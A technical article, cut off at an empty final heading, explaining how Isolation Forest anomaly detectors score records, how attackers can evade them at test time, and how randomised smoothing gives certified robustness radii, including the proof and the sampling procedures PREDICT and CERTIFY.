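# Randomised smoothing for Isolation Forest and other tree-based anomaly detectors

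## Isolation Forest, evasion and robustness certificates

Isolation Forest is an algorithm for anomaly detection, the task of picking out the few records in a dataset that differ markedly from the rest, such as fraudulent payments or network intrusions. Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou introduced it in 2008. It needs no labelled examples. It repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a record as suspicious if only a few splits separate it from all the others.

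Researchers studying attacks on classifiers developed randomised smoothing, mainly for neural networks that classify images. The method adds random noise to an input many times, takes a majority vote over the model's outputs, and uses the size of the majority to calculate a distance from the input within which the vote provably cannot change. An Isolation Forest, by contrast, is a collection of decision trees with no useful gradients and often no output beyond "normal" or "anomaly". Whether the guarantee carries over depends on how the forest turns a record into a label.

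### How the forest scores a point

Each record is a point x with d numerical features. To grow one isolation tree, the algorithm draws a random subsample of ψ training points and places them at the root. It picks a feature at random and draws a split value uniformly between the smallest and largest values of that feature among the points present. Points below the split value go to the left child and the rest go to the right. The algorithm repeats this step in each child until a node holds a single point (or only identical ones) or the tree reaches a depth limit. *Hybrid Isolation Forest* (Marteau, Soheily-Khah and Béchet, 2017) reproduces the original algorithm, in which the limit is log₂ ψ, rounded up. The nodes where growth stops are the leaves. A forest consists of many such trees, each with its own subsample.

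Any point, whether or not it was in the training data, can then travel down a finished tree to a leaf. Its path length in that tree is the number of splits it passes, plus a correction c(m), where m is the number of training points in the leaf. The correction stands in for the splits that the depth limit cut off. Its formula comes from the theory of binary search trees, where it gives the average length of an unsuccessful search among n items:

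c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n, with H(i) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i and c(1) = 0.

A leaf at depth 8 that still holds ten training points therefore gives a path length of 8 + c(10), about 11.86.

Outlying points tend to have short paths because the split value is drawn uniformly, so it is more likely to fall in a wide empty gap than a narrow one. For a single feature, *RIFT* (Szalai and Horváth, 2026) gives an exact formula for the expected depth of a training point in trees that use the full sample and have no depth limit. The formula is a sum over the gaps between neighbouring values, where each gap contributes its width divided by the distance from the point to the gap's far end. With the four values 0, 1, 2 and 10, the sum for the point at 10 is 8/8 + 1/9 + 1/10, or about 1.21 splits. For the point at 1 it is 1/1 + 1/1 + 8/9, or about 2.89. No such formula exists for two or more features, where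 the expected depth depends on the whole arrangement of the points.

The forest averages the path lengths over its trees and rescales the result into an anomaly score:

s(x) = 2^(−mean path length / c(ψ)).

The score approaches 1 as the mean path length approaches zero, equals 0.5 when the mean path length equals c(ψ), and approaches 0 as paths become very long. The detector labels a point as an anomaly when its score exceeds a threshold. The default threshold in the scikit-learn library is 0.5, but operators often choose their own, for example to keep false alarms at a fixed rate.

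The standard configuration has 100 trees, ψ = 256 and a depth limit of log₂ 256 = 8. H(255) is then about ln 255 + 0.5772 = 6.118, so c(256) ≈ 12.237 − 1.992 ≈ 10.24. (Summing the harmonic series exactly gives 10.25.) If the operator sets the threshold at s = 0.6, solving 2^(−h/10.24) = 0.6 gives h = 10.24 × 0.737 ≈ 7.55. The detector then returns "anomaly" when the mean path length is at most 7.55, or equivalently when the 100 path lengths add up to at most 755. We call this the example forest, and we write f for the base detector, which is a fitted forest together with its threshold.

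### Leaf boxes and jumps

Every split compares one feature with one number, so the points that reach a given leaf fill a box with sides parallel to the axes, called a leaf box. Path length is constant within each leaf box. *Functional Isolation Forest* (2019) states formally that the leaves of a tree partition the feature space and that path length is a piecewise constant function on it. Overlaying the 100 partitions of the example forest produces many smaller boxes. All 100 path lengths are constant within each of these boxes, so the score and the label are too. A tree of depth 8 has at most 255 splits, so the whole forest has at most 25,500 split values, spread over the features.

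The outermost boxes are unbounded, because no split value lies outside the range of the training data. Once a feature exceeds its highest split value, raising it further does not change the score, so a payment of ten million and one of ten billion can score the same.

A gradient shows which way to move an input to raise or lower the output, but the gradient of the score is zero inside every box. At an edge between boxes with different scores, the score jumps and the gradient does not exist. A single jump can change the label. For example, suppose a point has a mean path length of 7.50 in the example forest, which gives it a score of 0.602 and the label "anomaly". Suppose also that in one tree it sits just below a split, in a leaf with path length 3, and that the leaf across the split is the one computed above, with path length 11.86. Crossing the split adds 8.86 to the sum over trees and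 0.089 to the mean, which becomes 7.59. The score drops to 0.598 and the label becomes "normal". The move can be arbitrarily small, since only the side of the split matters.

### Evasion and the size of a change

In evasion, an attacker deliberately causes such a flip by altering an input at test time so that the detector labels an anomaly normal. *Treant* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) describes evasion attacks more broadly as crafted perturbations of test inputs that force prediction errors. The attacker wants the alteration to be small, because a thief must still be able to make purchases with a stolen card, and malicious traffic must still do its work. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) states the attacker's task as the optimisation problem of finding the input x′ closest to x that has a different label from x.

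The answer depends on the distance. The change is δ = x′ − x, for example δ = (3, −4, 0).

| Distance | What it measures | Value for δ = (3, −4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of features changed | 2 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 7 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares | 5 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 4 |

The ℓ0 norm best describes an attacker who can write anything in two fields of a form but can't change the others. The ℓ∞ norm suits one who can change every measurement, but only slightly. For a change to d features, the ℓ2 norm is at least the ℓ∞ norm and at most √d times the ℓ∞ norm. With 100 features, an attacker who can move each feature by up to 0.1 therefore has an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, so a guarantee that covers large changes in one norm may cover only small changes in another.

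Missing gradients do stop some attacks. The fast gradient sign method, one of the standard attacks surveyed in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022), moves every feature by a fixed step ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Inside a leaf box the gradient is zero, so the attack leaves the input unchanged. The intrusion-detection design in *SHIELD-IDS* (2026) relies on this when it screens incoming traffic with an Isolation Forest, on the argument that gradient-based methods cannot target the forest.

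An attacker does not need gradients, however. They can try changes to the input and keep those that lower the anomaly score. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, ran this kind of search against several network intrusion detectors, including an Isolation Forest of 200 trees fitted to benign traffic and set to a 1% false-alarm rate. The search tried a step up and a step down in each of 42 features that an attacker could plausibly control. The forest's detection rate, averaged over six attack families, fell from 10.5% to 0.5%.

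That result needs some care because the forest was a weak detector even before the attack, and nearly all of the 10.5% came from one family, port scans. The step was also large, typically a fivefold change in a feature, and Zaro treats it as a stress test rather than a realistic attack. Under the same search, a supervised random forest kept 99.8% of its detections. Zaro tentatively attributes this to many of its splits using features the attacker could not change. Both models are built from trees and have no gradients, so the lack of gradients cannot explain the difference.

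### What a certificate proves

A robustness certificate is a proof that a detector's label stays constant over a region around an input. It usually specifies a point x, a distance function and a certified radius r, and proves that every x′ within distance r of x receives the same label as x. The proof covers all attacks within that region, including ones not yet devised.

A failed attack doesn't establish a minimum distance from an input x to the nearest input with a different label. Suppose that distance is 0.8. A successful attack at distance 1.1 shows that it is at most 1.1, and a certificate of radius 0.5 shows that it is more than 0.5. An attack that searches within distance 1.0 can still fail if it misses the differently labelled input at 0.8. Such misses happen easily with trees, because a search that takes fixed steps can step over a narrow box with a different label.

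Zaro's experiments on the supervised random forest used both an attack search and an exact solver. At the largest budget, the search, which stepped through the trees' own split values, left 99.3% of attack flows detected. The solver, which can prove that a box contains no evading input, established that at least 98.8% of flows were safe and at most 99.3%. It reached no verdict on the remaining 0.5%. The search result was therefore close to the true figure, but the search alone could not have established that. Exact verification works on the original forest, without noise. Randomised smoothing instead replaces the base detector f with a smoothed detector g, which takes the majority vote of f over noisy copies of the input, and certifies g.

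A certificate also does not show that the label is correct. Marteau and colleagues fitted an Isolation Forest to points spread over a ring and tested it on two groups of anomalies, one near the ring's outer edge and one in the empty hole at its centre. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal point. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The forest reached 0.925 on the outer group and 0.441 on the central group. It treats points in the hole as normal because random axis-parallel cuts isolate them no faster than they isolate points on the ring. An anomaly in the middle of the hole could therefore have a valid certificate with a large radius for the label "normal".

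The certificates discussed here cover only changes to the test input, so they do not limit the damage from poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy written for the US standards institute NIST, treats evasion and poisoning as separate classes of attack on predictive models, according to the OECD's summary. An Isolation Forest is vulnerable to poisoning because it learns from unlabelled records, and an inserted record can shift the range from which the splits are drawn.

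### From probabilities to distances

Smoothing calculations use the function Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is at most z. Φ rises from 0 to 1, with Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) ≈ 0.841 and Φ(2) ≈ 0.977. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability back to z, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.999) ≈ 3.09. Φ⁻¹ grows slowly and without limit as the probability approaches 1.

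Suppose one feature of x lies 1.0 above the value at a single split, and we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.5. The noisy value stays above the split with probability Φ(1.0/0.5) = Φ(2) ≈ 0.977. We can recover the distance to the split from that probability and σ alone, since σ × Φ⁻¹(0.977) ≈ 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. The smoothing theorem uses the same conversion to give a guarantee for detectors with boundaries of any shape.

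### The same data, a different forest

Isolation Forest chooses its subsamples, features and split values at random, so two forests fitted to the same data with different random seeds are different detectors. *An Empirical Characterization of the Stability of Isolation Forest Results* (Azzari and Bicego, 2025) measured this variation on 12 datasets by comparing a first forest with 200 reruns on each, using the standard configuration of 100 trees. On Cover, which has 286,048 records, the AUC of the reruns averaged 0.886 but ranged from 0.796 to 0.949. On Annthyroid it ranged from 0.776 to 0.865, and on Breastw only from 0.982 to 0.990.

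Azzari and Bicego also counted how often a rerun differed from the first run by a statistically significant amount. The counts are very high on large datasets, such as 180 of 200 on Shuttle, but they overstate the practical problem. The AUC on Shuttle stayed between 0.995 and 0.999, and with 49,097 records even a trivial difference is statistically significant. The AUC ranges are a better guide, and they vary widely between datasets. Szalai and Horváth ran Isolation Forest with ten seeds on a large benchmark collection and found a relative standard deviation in AUC of about 2%.

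Morales, Ramírez and Ramos (2020) prove in *A Mathematical Assessment of the Isolation Random Forest Method for Anomaly Detection* that a point's mean depth converges to its expected value as the number of trees grows. In Azzari and Bicego's experiments, using up to 800 trees reduced the instability in many cases, but difficult datasets with many anomalies remained a problem.

AUC measures how well a detector ranks a whole dataset, and individual labels near the threshold can be much less stable than the AUC. As a rough illustration, suppose a point's path length has an expected value of 7.45 and a standard deviation of 2 from tree to tree. The mean over 100 trees then has a standard deviation of 2/√100 = 0.2. The example forest's threshold of 7.55 is half a standard deviation above the expected value, so forests fitted with about 1 − Φ(0.5) ≈ 31% of random seeds would label the point normal,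 and the rest would label it an anomaly. A certificate applies only to one fitted forest, so an operator who refits with a new seed has to certify again.

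## Why the smoothing guarantee holds for a detector without gradients

The smoothed detector g labels a record x by a vote of the base detector f over noisy copies of x, each made by adding independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every feature. The anomaly probability a(x) is the probability that f labels such a copy "anomaly", and the top-class probability p_A is the larger of a(x) and 1 − a(x).

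Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that when p_A exceeds one half, g returns the same label at x + δ for every change δ with Euclidean length less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Their general formula, for any number of labels, is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_B is the probability of the second most frequent label. With two labels, p_B is 1 − p_A, and the formula reduces to the one above. The result also holds if a lower bound replaces p_A, which matters when an operator can only estimate p_A from samples.

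The example forest returns "anomaly" when the mean path length is at most 7.55. Suppose, for illustration, that the mean path length of the noisy copies of some point x follows a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 1. The forest is fixed, so this spread comes entirely from the noise in the input. Then a(x) = Φ(7.55 − 10) = Φ(−2.45) ≈ 0.007, so the smoothed label is "normal", p_A is about 0.993, and R is about 2.45σ. With σ = 0.2, the certified radius is 0.49.

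Doubling σ might not double that radius, because more noise also changes the distribution of path lengths. If σ = 0.4 lowered the mean to 9 and raised the standard deviation to 1.5, the threshold would be 1.45/1.5 ≈ 0.97 standard deviations from the mean, and R would fall to 0.97 × 0.4 ≈ 0.39.

### The proof

Let δ be a fixed change to the input x. The noisy copies of x form a Gaussian cloud centred on x, and the noisy copies of x + δ form an identical cloud centred on x + δ. Let S be the set of inputs to which f gives the top label. A noisy copy of x lands in S with probability p_A. We need to show that a noisy copy of x + δ lands in S with probability above one half.

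We know nothing about the shape of S, so we look for the worst case: among all sets that the first cloud hits with probability p_A, which one does the second cloud hit least often? The answer depends on the ratio of the two densities at a point z, which is

exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ),

where ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of δ. The only part that varies with z is δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The ratio is small behind x and grows steadily in the direction of the change. The worst set therefore collects its probability from the places with the lowest ratio. It is a half-space H, everything on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with the boundary placed so that the first cloud hits H with probability p_A.

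Comparing S with H shows that no other set is worse than H. Both have probability p_A under the first cloud, so the part of S outside H and the part of H outside S have equal probability under it. The ratio of the second cloud's density to the first's equals a constant k on the boundary of H, is at least k outside H, and is at most k inside. Under the second cloud, the part of S outside H therefore has at least as much probability as the part of H outside S. Adding the region that S and H share to each part shows that the second cloud hits S at least as often as it hits H. This is essentially the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on the most powerful way to decide which of two distributions produced a sample.

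Only the calculation for H remains. Measured from x along δ, the first cloud is a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so the boundary of H lies at σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The second cloud has the same standard deviation but mean ‖δ‖. It lands in H with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which proves the theorem. The formula also shows how the guaranteed majority shrinks as the change grows. For the example point, with Φ⁻¹(p_A) = 2.45, it gives these values:

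| Length of the change | Guaranteed probability of "normal" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.993 |
| 1σ | 0.926 |
| 2σ | 0.674 |
| 2.45σ | 0.500 |
| 3σ | 0.291 |

### What the proof requires of the detector

The proof uses f only to define the set S, so f only needs to return a label for every input. It does not need to be continuous or provide scores or gradients. For a forest, S is a finite collection of leaf boxes, some of them unbounded, so it has a well-defined probability under Gaussian noise. Cohen and colleagues state the theorem for "any deterministic or random function", which covers a fitted Isolation Forest and also a detector that draws fresh random numbers at every call. The conditions on the noise are stricter, since it must be Gaussian with the same σ for every feature and every record.

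The vote is stable even though the forest's score jumps at its split values, because moving x slightly also moves the noise cloud only slightly, and nearly the same share of it lands in each box. The anomaly probability a(x) is a smooth function with a gradient everywhere, even though the forest's score has no useful gradient anywhere. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* that one can estimate such a gradient from hard labels alone. For a forest, one would draw noise vectors ε, set y to 1 when f labels x + ε an anomaly and to 0 otherwise, and average ε·y/σ² over the draws.

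Smoothing therefore gives an attacker a gradient that the forest itself lacks. In experiments on image classifiers, however, Salman and colleagues found that attacks using an estimate of this gradient were quite weak, and they suspect the estimate's variance is too high. No attack can change the label of g within R.

Gradients also help in training. Salman and colleagues used the network's gradients to find altered images that were hard to classify, then trained on them. This raised the share of ImageNet photographs that the smoothed classifier provably labelled correctly within radius 0.5 from 49% to 56%. They used Cohen and colleagues' certification method, and the gain came entirely from a base classifier that handled noise better. An Isolation Forest draws its splits at random and cannot be trained this way, so it has one fewer way to reach a high p_A, but the theorem applies to whatever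 p_A it has.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that applies the theorem to an Isolation Forest. The nearest work on trees is *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022), which smooths supervised ensembles of decision stumps, trees with a single split each. The nearest work on anomaly detection is *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024), whose detector looks for defects in photographs of manufactured goods. The detector scores an image with a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove noise, and labels the image an anomaly when the score exceeds a threshold, so its output has the same form as a thresholded forest's.

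That paper states its guarantee for the mean of the noisy scores, but the theorem covers only the majority label, and the two can give different labels. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the noisy copies of a point score 0.61 with probability 0.9 and 0.40 with probability 0.1. The majority label is "anomaly", with p_A = 0.9 and a certified radius of 1.28σ, but the mean score is 0.589, which is below the threshold even for the unaltered point. The paper's certified results take the label from the mean and the radius from the vote, so they are sound only where the two labels agree. An operator who wants to smooth the score itself needs a different bound.

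### Alarm thresholds other than one half

A majority vote may be the wrong rule for an operator who worries more about missed anomalies than false alarms. Such an operator could instead raise an alarm whenever a(x) exceeds some smaller value q, such as 0.1.

The half-space argument works for any starting probability, so it also covers this rule. Applied to the label "anomaly", it limits how far a(x) can fall. Applied to the label "normal", it limits how far a(x) can rise. Together the two bounds are

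Φ(Φ⁻¹(a(x)) − ‖δ‖/σ) ≤ a(x + δ) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(a(x)) + ‖δ‖/σ).

In other words, Φ⁻¹(a(x)) changes by at most ‖δ‖/σ. Salman and colleagues prove this property directly, by bounding the gradient of the smoothed function, and derive the theorem of Cohen and colleagues from it as a second proof. The alarm stays on, or stays off, for every change shorter than

σ |Φ⁻¹(a(x)) − Φ⁻¹(q)|.

Setting q = 0.5 recovers R, because Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0. The table compares the two rules for the example point and two others.

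| a(x) | Label and radius at q = 0.5 | Label and radius at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.007 | normal, 2.45σ | normal, 1.17σ |
| 0.30 | normal, 0.52σ | anomaly, 0.76σ |
| 0.90 | anomaly, 1.28σ | anomaly, 2.56σ |

Lowering q from 0.5 to 0.1 adds 1.28σ to the radius of every point that was already an anomaly, which makes evasion harder. It also shrinks the radius of points that remain normal by 1.28σ, and the detector now flags points with a(x) between 0.1 and 0.5, some of them wrongly.

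In *Detection as Regression* (2020), Chiang, Kumar and colleagues developed an equivalent method for systems that locate objects in images. They smooth a numerical output by taking a percentile of its values under noise. If the input changes by δ, this percentile stays between two other percentiles of the noisy values at the original input. The same shift of ‖δ‖/σ inside Φ gives these two percentiles. For the forest, a(x) exceeds q exactly when the (1 − q) quantile of the noisy scores is in the anomalous range, so the majority vote corresponds to the median score. A few extreme scores can move the mean across the threshold, as in the example with 0.61 and 0.40, but they barely affect the median.

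### The guarantee covers the smoothed detector only

The theorem applies to the smoothed detector g, which can disagree with the base detector f. Cohen and colleagues give a one-feature example that a tree with two splits could represent. In a version with σ = 1, f labels values between −0.613 and 0.613 as anomalies and everything else as normal, so it returns "anomaly" at x = 0. A noisy copy of that point falls outside the interval with probability 0.54, so g returns "normal" with a certified radius of Φ⁻¹(0.54) ≈ 0.10.

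If x = 0 is a true anomaly, the base detector f catches it, but the smoothed detector g misses it and has a valid certificate for the wrong label. The certificate covers only g, so if the operator keeps running f, an attacker can still look for a split to cross, however large the radius calculated for g. To benefit from the guarantee, the operator has to deploy g and accept its mistakes.

In an evasion attack, the detector receives only the altered record x′, not the original x, so the certificate must be computed at x′. This certificate is still useful because distance is symmetric. Suppose g labels x′ normal with a certified radius of 0.5. Then g also labels every record within 0.5 of x′ normal. If the attacker changed the record by less than 0.5, g would therefore have labelled the original normal too.

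### Why the forest's own randomness is not enough

An Isolation Forest already averages over random splits, and nearby points usually land on the same side of a random split. *Distance approximation using Isolation Forests* (Cortes, 2019) uses this to measure the similarity of two points by how many splits it takes to separate them. This raises the question of whether the forest's randomness could replace the added noise.

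Because the root split uses one of the d features and a split value chosen uniformly at random, two points inside the ranges that differ by δ end up in different branches with probability

(1/d) × Σ |δᵢ|/rangeᵢ,

where δᵢ is the difference in feature i. Small changes rarely separate the points, which looks like the beginning of a robustness guarantee.

Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, prove that random splits can provide a robustness guarantee. They scale every feature to lie between 0 and 1 and draw one split value per feature, uniformly between 0 and 2λ, where λ is at least 0.5. They replace each feature value with the midpoint of the part of the interval that contains it. A split value above 1 leaves the interval whole, and the feature becomes 0.5. After this step, two inputs differ only if some split falls between their values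 for a feature. This happens with probability at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ), where ‖δ‖₁ is the ℓ1 length of the change, so the probability of any label can change by no more than that. With λ = 1 and a top-class probability of 0.9, no change with an ℓ1 length below 0.8 can bring the probability down to one half.

The range in this construction is fixed, but in an isolation tree it shrinks with every split, so the formula for the root understates the risk further down. With a single feature, a tree grown to full depth places exactly one split in each gap between neighbouring training values, uniformly distributed within the gap. Two points 0.1 apart in a gap of width w therefore separate somewhere in the tree with probability 0.1/w. With the training values 0, 1, 2 and 10, that probability is 0.1 between 0 and 1, but only 0.1/10 = 0.01 at the root. If two training values lie 0.001 apart, a change of 0.001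 can be certain to cross a split. No single bound holds for all datasets, because the training data can contain arbitrarily small gaps.

A second difference is that the forest draws its splits once, during fitting. Levine and Feizi take their probability over all possible splits, so an attacker cannot choose a change that suits a particular draw. After fitting, the 100 trees of the example forest have fixed split values, and an attacker who can query the forest can look for changes that cross the most useful ones. Fitting a new forest for every query would remove this advantage but leave the problem of narrow gaps. The noise in Cohen and colleagues' theorem avoids both problems because it acts on the input, the operator sets its width, and it does not depend on the training data.

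### How tight the radius is

Cohen and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only p_A can guarantee a larger radius than R. For any change longer than R, the half-space detector from the proof has the same p_A at x, but the change flips its smoothed label.

Certifying a larger radius than the guarantee gives requires details of the particular forest, not just the knowledge that the detector consists of trees. For a change to a single feature, the worst half-space has its boundary perpendicular to that feature's axis, and a tree with one split produces that boundary. The guarantee is then exact, and the certified radius equals the distance from x to the split for any σ. A large enough forest can also approximate a slanted boundary with many small boxes.

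Such details can matter a great deal. In the two-split example above, the theorem certifies a radius of 0.10 at x = 0, but the true radius is infinite because g labels every input normal. Even when the noise is centred on the anomalous interval, only 46% of it falls inside, less than the majority needed to change g's label.

Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, measured the effect for a single supervised decision tree. The tree predicts a biophysical property of molecules from 1,024 binary features, each recording whether a chemical substructure is present, and the dataset contains 1,513 molecules. Because the features are binary, they used discrete noise, which kept each value with probability 0.8 and flipped it otherwise, and measured changes to the input by ℓ0 distance. They limited the tree to depth 10 and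 allowed it to use each feature at most once.

That last restriction allows an exact calculation. Changing one feature affects at most one node, and changes in the left branch don't affect the right branch. The algorithm works up from the leaves and finds, at each node, the most damaging way to divide a given number of changes between the node and its two branches. The result is the lowest prediction probability an attacker can cause. Lee and colleagues compared it with the general bound, which must hold for every classifier. The two differed by 0.358 on average over the training data when the attacker could change one feature, and by 0.402 when the attacker could change two.

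Such gaps arise because changing a feature affects a tree's prediction only when the noisy input reaches the node that uses that feature. With this noise, if a classifier read only the changed feature, a label's probability could fall from 0.8 to 0.2. In a tree, the change shifts the prediction at that node by at most 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A node three splits below the root receives the input with probability at most 0.8³ = 0.512, so the change can lower the label's probability by at most 0.6 × 0.512 ≈ 0.31.

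The general bound can also underestimate how robust a smoothed neural network is. Lee and colleagues smoothed a network that classifies black-and-white images of handwritten digits, then checked every possible change of one or two pixels. The bound certified that 92.1% of test images would still be labelled correctly after any one-pixel change, while the true figure was 95.4%. For two pixels, the bound certified 77.4%, and the true figure was 92.6%.

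The experiment with the molecule tree shows that a certificate that uses the structure of a tree can be much stronger than one based on p_A alone. We cannot use its figures to estimate how pessimistic R is for an Isolation Forest, because they are differences in probability for binary features and ℓ0 distance, while R is a Euclidean radius. The exact algorithm does not apply to an Isolation Forest either. An isolation tree can split the same numerical feature several times along one path, and the 100 trees of a forest all receive the same noisy record, so one altered feature can affect many nodes at once.

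## Estimating the probability of the top class by sampling

The certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) depends on the top-class probability p_A. Computing p_A exactly requires adding up the Gaussian probability of every box where the forest gives the top label, which is feasible only in some cases. The general method is to draw noisy copies of the record, count the labels and allow for sampling error. Cohen and colleagues give two procedures. PREDICT finds the label of the smoothed detector g, and CERTIFY also finds a radius.

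### What counts as a vote

The whole forest gives each noisy copy of x one label, which counts as one vote. The probability p_A is the share of these votes that go to the more frequent label.

The most likely mistake with a forest is to replace p_A with another number between 0 and 1, such as the share of trees that favour "anomaly". Suppose every tree in the example forest gives x a path length of 7. This is below the threshold of 7.55, so all the trees favour "anomaly", and using their share of 1 as p_A would give an infinite radius. But if noise pushes 40% of the copies into boxes where the mean path length exceeds 7.55, p_A is only 0.6 and the certified radius is 0.25σ.

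The anomaly score is no better as an estimate of the top class's probability. The noisy copies of the example point from the previous section have a mean path length of 10 on average, which corresponds to a score of 0.508. Putting that score into the formula gives a radius of 0.02σ, whereas the point's true certified radius is 2.45σ.

A related mistake is to count each tree's output as a separate vote. Running 10,000 noisy copies through 100 trees produces a million path lengths but only 10,000 votes. The 100 path lengths for each copy are not independent because they share the same noise, so a confidence bound based on a million votes would be far too tight.

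### PREDICT

The operator chooses a number of noisy copies n and an error rate α, often 0.001. PREDICT then works as follows:

1. Draw n noise vectors, add each one to x, and run f on the results.
2. Count the labels. Let n_A be the larger count and n_B the smaller.
3. Calculate the probability that n tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as n_A to n_B. This is the p-value of a two-sided binomial test.
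4. If the p-value is at most α, return the majority label. Otherwise abstain.

PREDICT returns a label other than g's with probability at most α. With α = 0.001, it needs at least 67 matching votes out of 100 to return a label, 553 out of 1,000, or about 51.7% of 10,000. For example, g labels a point with an anomaly probability a(x) of 0.40 as normal. PREDICT abstains on this point about 91% of the time with 100 copies, but almost always returns "normal" with 1,000.

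On ImageNet photographs with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found that PREDICT abstained on 12% of inputs with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. The rates for a forest could be quite different, because they depend on how many records have an a(x) close to one half.

### CERTIFY

CERTIFY uses two separate samples:

1. Draw a small sample of n₀ noisy copies, such as 100, and pick the label that f returns most often.
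2. Draw n fresh noisy copies, such as 100,000, and count the number k that receive this label.
3. From k and n, calculate a lower bound on the label's probability that holds with confidence 1 − α.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

With probability at least 1 − α, CERTIFY either abstains or returns a label that g assigns to every point within the returned radius of the input. If the small sample gives the wrong label, CERTIFY usually abstains. For example, when the true split is 55 to 45, the minority label wins a sample of 100 about 13% of the time. The large sample's estimate of that label's probability will then almost certainly be below one half, and CERTIFY will abstain.

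Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson lower bound (1934). This is the value of p, the probability of a vote for the chosen label, at which the chance of getting at least k such votes out of n equals α. Any smaller p would make at least k votes less likely.

*Double Down on Defense* (2026) applies the same two-sample procedure to image fingerprints with two possible outputs. It writes the bound as the α quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, or as 0 if k = 0. Many statistical libraries can compute this quantile. Cohen and colleagues use a Python function that returns a two-sided interval, so they pass it 2α and keep only the lower end.

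Suppose that 9,929 of 10,000 noisy copies of the example point are labelled "normal". The observed share is 0.9929, and with α = 0.001 the lower bound on p_A is about 0.9899. If p_A were 0.9899, the expected count would be 9,899 with a standard deviation of 10, so the observed count would be three standard deviations above the expected count. The certified radius is σ × Φ⁻¹(0.9899) ≈ 2.32σ. With σ = 0.2, that is 0.46, compared with 0.49 if p_A were known exactly.

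The same count also gives a certified radius when the alarm threshold q is not one half. The anomaly probability a(x) is at most 1 − 0.9899 = 0.0101. If the operator raises an alarm whenever a(x) exceeds q = 0.1, the label "normal" has a certified radius of (2.32 − 1.28)σ = 1.04σ.

### Why the samples must be separate

The Clopper–Pearson guarantee applies to a label chosen before the votes are counted. If an operator uses the same votes to choose the label and compute the bound, chance variation in favour of either label can produce a false certificate. When each label's true probability is exactly one half, each has up to a 0.1% chance of receiving a bound above one half. CERTIFY tests only one label, but an operator who tests whichever is ahead has up to a 0.2% chance of error. The operator can correct for this by using α/2, but drawing 100 extra copies to choose the label is usually simpler.

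Repeating the procedure until it gives a good answer is a more serious mistake. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that the first test uses up the whole error allowance α. If α is 0.1%, an operator who runs CERTIFY ten times on a record and keeps the largest radius has an error rate of up to about 1%.

### How the number of samples limits the radius

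Even if all n copies receive the same label, the lower bound is only α^(1/n), so the radius cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). The table shows this limit for α = 0.001 and the result for the example point when its votes match their expected share.

| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius | Votes for "normal" at the example point | Lower bound | Radius at the example point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 99 | 0.9113 | 1.35σ |
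| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 993 | 0.9805 | 2.06σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 9,929 | 0.9899 | 2.32σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 99,286 | 0.9920 | 2.41σ |

A limit of 4σ on the reported radius requires about 218,000 copies. For a record far inside the normal region, where nearly every noisy copy is normal, the reported radius depends more on n than on the forest. With 1,000 copies, the example point already gets 84% of its true radius of 2.45σ. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) derives an approximate formula for this loss of radius, which an operator could use to choose n.

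Voráček shows that the Clopper–Pearson bound is slightly too cautious and improves it using a random number W, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. When all the votes agree, the bound becomes (α/W)^(1/n), which is never below the original. For 10,000 copies and W = 0.5, the limit rises from 3.20σ to 3.23σ. The operator must draw W only once, since redrawing until W is small would invalidate the guarantee.

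More samples can bring the estimated radius closer to σΦ⁻¹(p_A), but they cannot change p_A itself. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) used a statistical model fitted to image networks to compare taking more samples with improving the base classifier. For one example, taking 50 times as many samples raised the expected radius by 28%, while averaging 50 networks raised it by 191% because the averaged output varied less under noise. An Isolation Forest already averages over its trees, and nobody appears to have measured how much adding more trees would increase the radius.

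### The cost for a forest

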